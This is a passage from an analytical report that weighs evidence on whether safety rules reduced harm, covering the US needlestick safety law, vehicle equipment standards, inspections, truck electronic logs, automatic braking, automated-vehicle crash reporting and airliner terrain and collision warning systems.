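Some of the evidence suggests that the Act helped reduce injuries. Injury rates had been rising slightly before 2001, so the fall did not continue an earlier trend. Splashes of blood, which the Act did not directly address, fell less than needle injuries. That comparison is weak because staff reported fewer than a third as many splashes as needle injuries.

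The state laws and OSHA's 1999 directive are the most obvious rival explanations. Massachusetts and New York passed their laws in August and November 2000, so hospitals there would have been changing needles at about the same time even without the federal Act. The study cannot separate these effects because the Act covered the whole country and left no comparison group.

The timing of the fall is also odd, because OSHA's revised standard took effect only in April 2001. If the injury rate had stayed the same until then, it would have had to be about 54 per cent lower for the rest of the year to produce a 38 per cent fall over 2001. Hospitals that had not yet replaced most of their needles could hardly have achieved that. They may have started replacing needles earlier because of the other rules, but then the rate should have begun to fall in 2000.

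Changes in the sample may explain part of the drop. The rates before the Act came from 49 hospitals and the later ones from 45, and hospitals joined and left throughout. The published totals imply that the average hospital in the later period had about 20 per cent fewer employees. The researchers adjusted for teaching status but not for size. But a related study of the same network, described below, found a highly significant fall outside surgery among 56 hospitals that contributed data in both periods, so the changing sample probably does not explain the whole drop.

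Many workers never report a needlestick, but under-reporting is a smaller problem here because the Act required employers to keep a more detailed log, which should have increased reporting. If it did, the true fall in injuries was larger than the recorded one.

Differences between devices provide stronger evidence than the timing of the national decline. According to Jagger and colleagues, injuries fell by 59 per cent for blood-drawing needles and 53 per cent for intravenous catheters, the devices that hospitals most widely replaced with protected versions. Injuries did not fall for suture needles and scalpels, whose safer versions had less than 5 per cent of the market. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had no protected needles before the law and switched almost completely afterwards. Its injuries fell by 58 per cent overall and by 71 per cent for hollow needles.

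The devices very probably reduced injuries, and the Act probably made hospitals adopt them faster. It is unknown how much of the fall would have happened under the state laws and the 1999 directive alone.

### Why surgery was different

*Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings versus Nonsurgical Settings* (Jagger, Berguer and colleagues, 2010) compared injuries inside and outside surgical settings at 87 EPINet hospitals.

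| Injuries per 100 occupied beds | 1993–2000 | 2001–06 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside surgery | 24.1 | 16.5 | −31.6% |
| Surgery | 6.3 | 6.8 | +6.5% |

Adding the two rows gives an overall fall of about 23 per cent, much less than the 38 per cent in the letter. The two studies used different years and denominators, and the 2010 article left out some injuries, including those to anaesthetists, but the gap still shows how much the estimated fall depends on the method.

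Surgery is a rough comparison group, because anything that affected whole hospitals should have affected it too. Relative to the trend in surgery, injuries elsewhere fell by about 36 per cent. However, surgical staff are among the least likely to report injuries, so better reporting could explain the small rise in recorded surgical injuries.

The Act also applied to operating rooms, but protected devices caused less than 1 per cent of surgical injuries both before and after it, which suggests that hardly anyone used them. Suture needles caused 43 per cent of the injuries and scalpels 17 per cent. More than half of the suture needle injuries happened during stitching, when the point has to be exposed, so a shield that closes afterwards could not have prevented them.

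Surgeons can use blunt needles to stitch muscle and the tissue around it, and one study cited in the article estimated that this would prevent 59 per cent of suture needle injuries. But surgeons usually choose the instruments and had only 16 per cent of the injuries, while nurses and technicians had two thirds. The Act gave front-line staff a say in choosing equipment, but this had little visible effect in surgery.

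### Injury rates since 2005

The Act requires employers to keep injury logs but not to send them to a national register, so later national figures depend on voluntary surveys. Massachusetts has collected reports from all its licensed hospitals since 2002, so its figures are not distorted by hospitals joining or leaving a survey. In *Sharps Injuries among Hospital Workers in Massachusetts*, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2025) found that injuries per licensed bed fell by 2.5 per cent a year from 2002 to 2009, or about 16 per cent in total, and then stayed level until 2022. Injuries per full-time-equivalent employee in acute care hospitals fell by 4.8 per cent a year until 2009, or about 29 per cent in total, and did not change significantly afterwards.

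EPINet data suggest a reversal. The table comes from the International Safety Center's *EPINet Report for Needlestick and Sharp Object Injuries* (2025) and its reports for 2013, 2022 and 2023.

| Injuries per 100 occupied beds | 2013 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 21.4 | 29.2 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Teaching hospitals | 22.9 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 39.1 |
| Other hospitals | 18.7 | 18.4 | 24.8 | 26.8 |

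The rate had already reached 33.8 in 2017, according to the newsletter Hospital Employee Health. Teaching hospitals had a larger share of the beds in 2024 than in 2013, but rates rose at both teaching and non-teaching hospitals, so this shift explains only part of the increase. Only about 40 hospitals take part, and the 46 per cent rise in the non-teaching rate over two years may reflect changes in reporting or in which hospitals took part.

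Occupied beds have also become a worse measure of exposure, because operations on patients who go home the same day can cause injuries but add no overnight stays. In 2024, 44 per cent of EPINet injuries happened in operating or recovery rooms. That implies about 16 injuries in those rooms per 100 occupied beds, more than double the 2001–06 rate. The rate elsewhere was about 20, still below the 24.1 recorded before the Act. Most of the rise since 2001–06 therefore seems to come from surgery, where the Act had achieved least.

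The EXPO-S.T.O.P. surveys, run by an association of occupational health professionals, found about 1.8 injuries per 100 full-time-equivalent employees in 2023, according to a summary by Piser for Daniels Health, which sells containers for used needles. That is lower than the 2.48 in Phillips's data for 2001–05, although the hospitals differ. The Massachusetts series is the most reliable of the three and suggests that progress stopped around 2010 without reversing.

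### Needles that staff must activate

Protected needles still injure people, and in Massachusetts they caused 51 per cent of injuries in 2022. Hospitals now use them for most injections and blood tests, so this share does not mean that they are as dangerous as the old ones. EPINet put the share at only 20 per cent in 2024, even though surgery accounted for a similar proportion of injuries in both systems. Staff may differ in how they recognise or record safety features.

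Many of these needles protect people only if the user slides a sheath or closes a cap after the procedure. Among the 302 EPINet injuries in 2024 with details on activation, the device was not activated in 64 per cent and only partly activated in another 30 per cent. Carelessness explains only some of these cases. In answers to a separate question, half of the injuries happened before activation, which includes while the needle was still in use. Another third happened during activation, when the user's hand may be close to the point.

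Automatic (passive) devices cover or retract the needle without an extra step by the user. They should prevent injuries caused by forgetting to activate the mechanism or fumbling with it, but they cannot protect someone while the needle is exposed during a procedure.

*Time Trends of Percutaneous Injuries in Hospital Nurses* followed a university hospital in northern Italy that gradually introduced automatic devices between 2007 and 2016. Injury rates fell by about 21 per cent a year among day-shift nurses. Among night-shift nurses, they fell by 19 per cent a year until 2012, then rose by 13.5 per cent a year. By 2016, night-shift nurses were much more likely than day-shift nurses to be younger and less qualified or experienced, so staffing may have offset some of the devices' benefit. The European Union adopted a directive on sharps injuries in 2010, but data from one hospital that was already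 changing its needles cannot establish whether the directive reduced injuries.

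## Road vehicles: equipment standards, periodic inspections and electronic driving logs

Like manual sheaths on needles, seat belts protect only the people who use them. New American cars have had belts since the 1960s, but fewer than 15 per cent of people wore them in 1983. Later devices, such as electronic stability control, work without action by the driver. Governments have also required periodic inspections of cars already on the road and electronic records of truck drivers' hours. The evidence of lives saved is strong for equipment, weak for inspections and so far missing for electronic records.

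### How the government counts lives saved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the equipment standards for new vehicles in the United States. Nobody can identify the people a given device has saved, so the agency estimates their number in two steps. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), by a retired NHTSA statistician, explains the method.

The first step estimates how much each device reduces the risk of death, usually by comparing vehicles of the same model built just before and just after the manufacturer added it. The second step applies that estimate to the records of people who did die. If a device cuts deaths by a proportion e, and D people died in vehicles that had it, then

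deaths without the device = D / (1 − e), so lives saved = D × e / (1 − e)

For a car with several devices, the model removes them one at a time, starting with the newest. Kahane gives the example of 381 belted drivers who died in head-on collisions in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Air bags cut such deaths by 25.3 per cent, so 510 drivers would have died without them (381 / 0.747). Belts cut them by 42 per cent, so 879 would have died without air bags or belts. If the steering columns had also been rigid, 1,000 would have died. The three devices together saved 619 people.

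The order of removal affects how many lives are credited to each device, but not the total. Kahane credits seat belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official figure is 12,174. Kahane's figure assumes a car with 1960 technology, and the official figure assumes that all the other devices stay in place.

Kahane estimates that 27,621 lives were saved in 2012 and 613,501 from 1960 to 2012. He also estimates that, given the same driver, roads and mileage, an occupant's risk of death was 56 per cent lower in the average vehicle on the road in 2012 than in one from the late 1950s. A successor study, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), estimates that 40,099 lives were saved in 2019. It values that year's benefits at 23 times the cost of the equipment, or five times if it counts only economic losses and excludes the value of lost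 life and quality of life.

Kahane calls it a "leap of faith" to infer survivors from a count of deaths. The total of lives saved assumes people would have driven the same distances in the same way without the devices. With twice as many deaths, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which Kahane accepts could have saved some of the same people. The model also includes only devices with a statistically significant effect on deaths. A device that slightly increased deaths would not reduce the total, so this selection probably makes the total somewhat too high.

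Much of the gain depended on other laws. The estimated number of lives saved rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mainly because states began to require people to wear the seat belts their cars already had.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control detects when a vehicle is about to lose its grip on the road, then brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to keep the vehicle on course. Because it acts before a crash, it should lower the accident rate, not just the case fatality rate.

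All new cars and light trucks had electronic stability control from 2012, but only 20 per cent of the cars and 22 per cent of the light trucks on the road had it then. Kahane estimates that it saved 1,362 people that year. *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* shows that the annual number of lives saved kept rising after the system became universal in new vehicles.

| Year | Occupants saved |
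|---|---|
| 2011 | 896 |
| 2012 | 1,225 |
| 2013 | 1,380 |
| 2014 | 1,575 |
| 2015 | 1,949 |

The 2012 figure is 137 lower than Kahane's, partly because his total includes 38 motorcyclists. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in method, which gives some idea of how uncertain these estimates are.

The benefit grows with the share of vehicles that have the device. Lives saved in a year are roughly P × s × e, where P is the number of people who would have died without the device, s is the share of them in vehicles that have it, and e is its effectiveness. By Kahane's figures, about 21,700 occupants died in 2012 and another 1,324 would have died without stability control, so P was about 23,000. If s was 21 per cent, e was about 27 per cent (1,324 / 4,830). Newer vehicles cover more miles, so s was probably above 21 per cent and e may have been lower. At 27 per cent effectiveness,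 stability control in every vehicle would have saved about 6,300 people in 2012.

Such a fleet takes a long time to build up. The average American car is 12.5 years old, according to an industry analysis cited in Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2023). Americans buy about 17 million new vehicles a year and own about 284 million, so sales replace about 6 per cent of the fleet each year. At that rate, the share would rise from 21 per cent in 2012 to about 63 per cent by 2019 and 100 per cent around 2025, or later in practice because some old cars last for decades.

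This delay makes an equipment standard's effect hard to detect in national totals. Between 2011 and 2015, the number of lives saved by stability control rose by about 260 each year, but other causes regularly change annual occupant deaths by a thousand or more. In an interrupted time series, the standard would appear as a slight change in slope rather than a jump. Comparing vehicles with and without the device avoids this problem, provided the drivers are similar.

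Leon Robertson, who wrote the 1977 critique of Peltzman, found 42 per cent fewer deaths in vehicles with stability control, according to ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*. Kahane's figures imply a reduction of 27 per cent. Manufacturers often introduce new safety systems on expensive models, whose buyers may drive more carefully. Comparing the same model before and after it gained stability control removes much of this difference between drivers, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

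### How much of the gain came from the standards

Manufacturers install many devices before the law requires them, so Simons and colleagues divide the benefit into a voluntary part and a part due to the standards. They assume that, without the standard, the share of vehicles with a device would never have grown beyond its level in the last model year to begin before NHTSA proposed the rule. If 30 per cent of cars had the device then and all have it later, they credit the standard with the other 70 per cent. By this method the standards account for 69 per cent of the lives saved in 2019 and 64 per cent of those saved since 1968.

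If a device is already spreading quickly, it is a poor assumption that its share of new vehicles would have stayed constant without a rule. NHTSA proposed the stability control standard in September 2006, so the 2007 model year is the baseline. Between 2004 and 2007 the share of new light trucks with stability control rose from 16.8 to 49.4 per cent, or about 11 percentage points a year. At that pace every new light truck would have had it by about 2012, the year it became compulsory. The share of new cars with it rose more slowly, from 12.5 to 20.2 per cent, and at that pace would have taken about 30 more years to reach 100 per cent. The standard probably made a large difference for cars and a much smaller one for light trucks.

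NHTSA's announcement of the new research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. Simons and colleagues attribute only 552,174 of those prevented deaths to the standards.

Public crash ratings also led manufacturers to improve their cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, tests new models and publishes the results. Its paper *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* estimates that these improvements saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024, or about 1,900 a year. This estimate also assumes that the share of good vehicles would have stayed constant without the ratings, in this case at its level when each test began, so it may credit the ratings with improvements that would have happened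 anyway.

### Whether drivers offset the gain

Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. Kahane's model cannot test this because it holds driving behaviour constant, and neither can some of the studies behind it. One method used in those studies, double-pair comparison, involves two people in the same vehicle, such as a belted driver and an unbelted passenger. It gives a good estimate of how belts affect survival in a crash, but it cannot show whether belts make drivers more reckless, because both people would be in any crash the recklessness caused.

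Laws requiring seat belt use allow a better test, because states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used these differences to estimate how belt use affects deaths inside and outside cars. Higher belt use reduced deaths among occupants, though by less than the government had predicted, and did not significantly increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Together, these results count against a full offset.

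The evidence on antilock brakes, which let drivers steer while braking hard by keeping the wheels from locking, is less reassuring. NHTSA's review found that they prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) accounted for cautious drivers being more likely to buy cars with air bags and antilock brakes. They found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

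That explanation is more plausible for brakes, which drivers can feel working, than for air bags, which most drivers never see inflate. The study also conflicts with NHTSA's estimate that air bags cut deaths among belted drivers in head-on collisions by a quarter, although the two measure different outcomes. Drivers probably offset part of the benefit of some devices, but the evidence is strongly against Peltzman's original finding that they offset all of it.

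### Periodic inspections

Massachusetts began regular vehicle inspections in 1926. Federal legislation in 1966 pushed the other states to follow by threatening their highway funds. Congress gave states back the choice in 1976, and many have since stopped inspections. *It's No Accident* (Hoagland and Woolley, 2018) cites an estimate that inspections cost drivers about $24 to $55 per vehicle.

The most informative study of individual cars, *Effects on accidents of periodic motor vehicle inspection in Norway* (Christensen and Elvik, 2007), combined inspection records with accident data from a large insurance company. Cars with more technical defects had more accidents. Inspections greatly reduced the number of defects but did not reduce accidents.

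These findings seem to contradict each other, since repairing dangerous defects ought to prevent accidents. Christensen and Elvik suggest two explanations. Owners who neglect their cars may also drive less carefully, and so have more accidents even in a well-maintained car. Drivers may also adjust to the car's condition, such as by slowing down when the brakes are weak and speeding up again after the repair. Compliance, measured here by the number of defects, improved without any improvement in the outcome.

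New Jersey ended safety inspections in August 2010 and kept only emissions tests, so researchers could test the effect of removing inspections. Hoagland and Woolley examined fatal accidents from 2000 to 2015 and separately counted those in which a vehicle failure played a part. They assigned each accident to the state where the vehicle was registered, because a New Jersey car with bad brakes can crash in Pennsylvania.

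No neighbouring state had followed the same trend as New Jersey before the repeal, so the researchers compared New Jersey with a weighted average of several states that kept inspections. This method, called a synthetic control, sets the weights so that the average matches the earlier trend as closely as possible. For yearly deaths from vehicle failure, the comparison was about 41 per cent Massachusetts, 32 per cent Virginia and 26 per cent Rhode Island. Its correlation with New Jersey before the repeal was 0.78, compared with −0.39 for Pennsylvania alone. The monthly version fitted much less well, with a correlation of 0.21.

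After the repeal, New Jersey had slightly fewer deaths from vehicle failure than the comparison, but the difference was not significant. The difference also did not grow over the next five years, as it should have if uninspected cars were gradually deteriorating. Conventional comparisons with groups of nearby states gave similar results, except that a comparison with one group implied a significant fall in such deaths after the repeal. Hoagland and Woolley reasonably attributed this to a badly matched group, because the result disappeared when they added or removed states.

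To judge whether New Jersey was unusual, Hoagland and Woolley repeated the analysis as if each of 15 other states had ended inspections. Even if New Jersey had shown the largest increase of the 16 states, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent, so this test alone could not have reached the usual 5 per cent significance level.

### Why inspections show so little effect

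Vehicle defects contribute to few crashes. In New Jersey they contributed to about 2 per cent both before and after the state ended its safety inspections, according to Claims Journal's *No Rise in New Jersey Crashes Despite End of DMV Safety Inspections* (2014). GAO's *Vehicle Safety Inspections* (2015) gave a national range of 2 to 7 per cent. It also reported that officials in 15 states believed their inspections improved safety, but that most studies had found no significant difference in crash rates between states with and without inspections.

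The share of crashes due to defects limits how many crashes inspections can prevent. If defects would contribute to 2 per cent of crashes without inspections, and inspections prevent half of those, total crashes fall by about 1 per cent. A study of all crashes would almost certainly miss a change that small.

Vehicles registered in New Jersey were involved in about 650 fatal accidents a year. Suppose defects contributed to 2 per cent of them, or 13 a year, and the repeal raised that by half to 19.5. By the formula in the first section, detecting the increase among all fatal accidents would take about 240 years of data on each side of the repeal. Counting only accidents that involved a vehicle failure, as Hoagland and Woolley did, reduces this to about six years. Their approach could therefore plausibly detect a rise of that size, but not a much smaller one. It also depends on police noticing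 the defect, and a worn brake is harder to spot after a crash than a burst tyre.

Hoagland and Woolley cite some older studies that found a benefit from inspections (Loeb and Gilad, 1984; White, 1986; Loeb, 1990), but most later research found none. Keeler (1994) concluded that inspections had worked until the late 1970s but not afterwards. Cars have since become more reliable, so inspections could once have saved lives even if they have little left to prevent now. Better research methods may also explain part of the change in findings. Peck and colleagues (2015), often cited in favour of inspections, found that defective cars in Pennsylvania were more likely to be in fatal crashes. But the state's inspection rules did not change during the study, so it could not show that inspections prevented such crashes.

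Many cars on the road have faults. About 31 per cent of the vehicles that New Jersey spot-checked at the roadside in 2014 failed, according to Insurance Journal's *Car Safety Tickets on Rise in New Jersey* (2015). Between 2009 and 2014, police tickets for damaged windscreens rose by nearly 39 per cent and those for worn tyres by 10 per cent, while tickets for faulty brakes fell. Tickets reflect what police look for as well as the condition of cars. Even if windscreens and tyres did get worse, Hoagland and Woolley found no corresponding rise in the deaths they counted.

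Texas ended safety inspections for most non-commercial vehicles in January 2025. It should eventually provide a better test of ending inspections than New Jersey, because it has many more cars. The first year of data will show little, because cars inspected in late 2024 had not had long to deteriorate. Road deaths also fell by 6.7 per cent nationwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), so a fall in Texas would not by itself show that ending inspections was harmless.

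### Electronic logs for truck drivers

Tired truck drivers are dangerous, so federal rules limit their hours. A driver carrying freight may generally drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period that follows 10 hours off duty. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Since December 2017, most long-distance trucks have had to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and automatically records when the truck is moving. In April 2018, inspectors began ordering trucks without one off the road.

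Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, used federal inspection and crash records to study the electronic logging rule. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed logging devices years earlier, so the rule affected them little and they could serve as a comparison group for small companies.

Violations of the hours limits fell quickly under the rule, most of all among small companies, but crashes did not fall. Drivers for small companies also committed more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding. Scott and colleagues suggest that drivers who could no longer hide extra hours tried to cover the same distance in less time. Many truckers are paid by the mile, so shorter hours cost them money unless they drive faster.

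This differs from the behaviour Peltzman described, in which drivers took more risks because a device protected them. Here the rule made drivers' time scarcer, much as the 24-hour halibut openings in Alaska had done for fishing crews. A limit on hours may therefore work better if companies also change how they pay drivers or schedule deliveries.

The speeding could have other explanations. For example, officers may have caught more speeding drivers because they spent less time checking paper logs. But that should have affected large companies too, and the increase was concentrated among small ones.

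The crash result is less conclusive than the fall in hours violations, which shows only that more drivers kept to the limits. The federal trucking regulator had predicted that electronic logs would save 26 lives a year, while crashes involving large trucks kill more than 4,000 people a year. Detecting a fall from 4,000 to 3,974 would take more than 90 years of data from before the rule and as many from after it. The study gives good reason to doubt that the devices greatly reduced crashes, but it could not have ruled out a benefit as small as the regulator expected.

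### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2024, NHTSA issued a standard requiring these systems, with pedestrian detection, on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Twenty manufacturers had voluntarily promised in 2016 to fit a simpler version. The evidence so far comes from those earlier systems, so it does not directly measure the standard's effect.

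The Crash Report, an anonymous website, cites IIHS estimates that automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes by 50 per cent and collisions with pedestrians by 27 per cent. Axios reports research by the Highway Loss Data Institute that links vehicle safety technology to fewer insurance claims. Claims are common enough to show differences that deaths are too rare to show, although most claims involve minor damage.

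NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives a year once all vehicles comply, about 1 per cent of current road deaths. That share is much smaller than the fall in rear-end crashes, partly because most such crashes are not fatal and many new vehicles already have some form of the system. Current systems also perform worst in the situations where they could save the most people. Brian Tefft, a researcher at the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, told Streetsblog USA that they have trouble preventing collisions with pedestrians at higher speeds and in the dark.

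The Crash Report estimates that it will take until about 2046 for nearly all vehicles to have the required system. If the benefit grows evenly until then, the standard will save about 21 more people each year than the year before. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, about 2,600 fewer than in 2024, and automatic braking can explain only a small part of such a sudden drop.

Projections for driver assistance as a whole are much larger. The National Safety Council cites a study estimating that these technologies could prevent 249,400 deaths over 30 years, or about 8,300 a year. That figure depends on assumptions about how quickly people buy the systems, how well they work and whether drivers keep them switched on. By 2029, only 24 per cent of registered vehicles are likely to have cruise control that also keeps the car in its lane.

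### Crash reporting for automated vehicles

Automated vehicles have no comparable federal performance standard, but since June 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. The requirement covers vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA relaxed some of the requirements in June 2025.

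A duty to report crashes can help the agency find a defect and order a recall, but it does not prevent crashes by itself. The reports are a poor basis for comparing companies, because they do not include the total miles driven with the system on, which are needed to calculate crash rates. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints, and may look more dangerous only because it has better records.

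Researchers can calculate crash rates if a company publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found far fewer injury crashes per mile than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same cities. That estimate has to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, and independent researchers would need to check how the company did this. The distance was also too short to compare deaths, because human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance at the 2025 national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles.

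## Airliners: terrain and collision warnings and the 1,500-hour pilot rule

Airliners must carry devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground or another aircraft. Regulators and legislators required these devices after a series of crashes, and both kinds of accident have since become very rare. The evidence of benefit is strongest for the terrain warnings, though better navigation also helped reduce those crashes. Since 2013 most new American airline pilots have also needed 1,500 hours of flying experience, but it is much harder to tell whether that rule has saved lives.

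### Warnings about the ground

In a controlled flight into terrain, a qualified crew flies a working aircraft into ground, water or an obstacle without realising it is there. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early in poor visibility and hit a mountain about 25 miles west of Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

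Less than three weeks later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule requiring the system on large airliners. The crash may only have hastened the decision. Studies since the early 1970s had already found that such a device could prevent many of these accidents, according to the history in a later FAA rule, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000).

Don Bateman, an engineer at Bendix, had built the first system by linking a radio altimeter to recorded warnings such as "Pull up", as Aviation Today's *Terrain Avoidance Technology* (2006) describes. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below, so the system could not detect a mountain ahead. It also became less sensitive once the crew lowered the wheels and flaps, because a landing aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, so a crew descending short of the runway might get no warning. Early versions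 also gave many false alarms.

The first blind spot contributed to a crash near Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995. The crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 selected the wrong radio beacon in the navigation computer, and the plane hit a ridge, killing 159 people. The plane had the required warning system, but the alarm came too late.

The newer terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position and flight path with a stored map of the terrain. It can warn of a mountain well ahead, and it keeps working when the aircraft is ready to land. In March 2000 the FAA required TAWS on turbine-powered airliners and on most other turbine-powered aeroplanes with at least six passenger seats. Aeroplanes built after 29 March 2002 had to have it from the start, and older ones by 29 March 2005. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that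 sets global standards, chose a deadline of January 2007 for larger turbine-powered aeroplanes.

### How much the terrain warnings helped

Before issuing the rule, the FAA paid the government's Volpe research centre to reconstruct past accidents. Volpe examined 44 crashes of private and corporate aircraft between 1985 and 1994, and concluded that the old system could have prevented 33 of them and that TAWS could have prevented 42. A business aviation association objected that only six of the crashes might have been controlled flights into terrain, and blamed most of those on poor procedures or bad weather. The FAA replied that such accidents always have other causes too, which is a good answer because a warning can save a crew from its own mistake. But a reconstruction cannot show that the pilots would have responded correctly to the warning.

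Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, an FAA report, found that no American aeroplane with TAWS had ever had a controlled flight into terrain. This early record is weaker evidence than it sounds. The FAA estimated that TAWS would prevent 0.038 accidents per million flight hours in airline jets that already had a modern version of the old system. At that rate, those jets would have had only about two such accidents without TAWS in fifty million hours, or about five years of flying at their 1986–95 pace. Even if TAWS did nothing, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of no accidents in that time.

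Worldwide figures cover many more flights. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal controlled flights into terrain per million flights fell by 94 per cent in 20 years, using ten-year averages. Over the same period, the share of flights by aircraft with both TAWS and a flight management system, which computes the route and position, rose from 68 to 99 per cent, so the unequipped share fell from 32 to 1 per cent. If only unequipped aircraft had these accidents, and their risk stayed constant, the rate would have fallen by about 97 per cent, which is close to the actual fall.

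These figures cannot separate the effect of TAWS from that of the navigation equipment. Airbus also reports an 87 per cent lower rate among the generation of jets introduced in the 1980s than among the previous one, but the newer jets also had flight management systems and electronic map displays, and a crew that can see its position on a map is less likely to need a terrain warning.

Adding a device to existing aircraft gives a better test. After the FAA extended the first warning system to smaller commercial turboprops in 1992, their risk of hitting terrain fell by a factor of 20 to 30, according to the manufacturer, AlliedSignal. The FAA cites this estimate without giving the underlying accident counts, and AlliedSignal had an interest in reporting a large effect.

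Individual near misses also suggest that the warnings work. In December 2002 a Philippine Airlines jet approaching Guam cleared a hill by a few metres after its crew received a warning. A ground-based system had also alerted the controller, but he cancelled the alert without telling the pilots, according to FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall*. FlightGlobal reports that Bateman, by then at Honeywell, counted more than 30 incidents in which the newer system gave a timely warning, though some of those crews might have noticed the danger anyway.

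Bateman also estimated that the risk for large jets registered in North America and western Europe had fallen a hundredfold since 1975, to one accident in 93 million flights, while the risk elsewhere was stagnant at one in 16 million. These figures are inconsistent, because they imply that the first group's risk in 1975 was about one in 930,000, which would have made the regions that had not improved 17 times safer at the time. The contrast between regions may still be real, but the ratios are unreliable.

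Training alone had not solved the problem. The FAA pointed out that controlled flight into terrain was still the leading cause of death in commercial aviation, even though airline pilots had access to the best training in the world. By mid-1999 airlines had fitted or ordered the device for 59 per cent of American airline jets, but only 11 per cent of airline turboprops. The mandate therefore probably made the most difference to turboprops, much as the stability control standard did more for cars than for light trucks.

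These accidents still happen. In 2025, a turboprop hit terrain in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, killing 48 people, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. Airbus's figures exclude the crash because they cover only Western-built jets.

### Warnings about other aircraft

Research on collision avoidance began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in the mid-1950s. A collision near San Diego in 1978 led the FAA to expand the work. Another near Cerritos, California, in 1986 led Congress to pass a law in 1987 ordering the FAA to require a collision-avoidance system on large airliners by the end of 1992. Congress later extended the deadline to the end of 1993. ICAO made the system compulsory worldwide in 2003 for aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats, and in 2005 for those with more than 19.

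Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the device, known as TCAS, works. Once a second it sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The time a reply takes gives the distance. TCAS then estimates how soon the aircraft will be closest to each other, which is roughly

time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

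If a collision looks likely within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, a TCAS voice alert says "traffic, traffic" and the pilots look for the other aircraft. When the predicted collision is 15 to 35 seconds away, TCAS tells them to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. Two jets closing head-on at a combined 900 knots are almost nine nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they would meet.

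TCAS calculates whether climbing or descending would leave more room between the aircraft, assuming that the pilots take five seconds to respond and the other aircraft continues in a straight line. If both aircraft have TCAS, the devices communicate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. TCAS never advises a turn because it cannot measure the direction of the other aircraft accurately enough. It also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

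Mid-air collisions per flight hour fell about tenfold between 1970 and the mid-2000s, to one per 100 million hours, but the first commercial TCAS units began flying only in 1990. Kuchar and Drumm credit better air traffic surveillance and procedures for the low collision rate, and say that TCAS has prevented several catastrophes. Its share of the improvement is uncertain because controllers normally keep aircraft far enough apart that TCAS is not needed.

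### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the TCAS units on the two aircraft issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian pilots followed the controller while the cargo pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

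The controller did not know what the devices had advised. In January 2001 a similar conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS advice had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide. German investigators found that the international rules on whether pilots should obey the controller or TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

In November 2003 ICAO clarified that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. This works because the TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate their advice, which a controller may not know about. The rule protects people only if crews obey it. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that simulations that treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk where pilots are less likely to respond.

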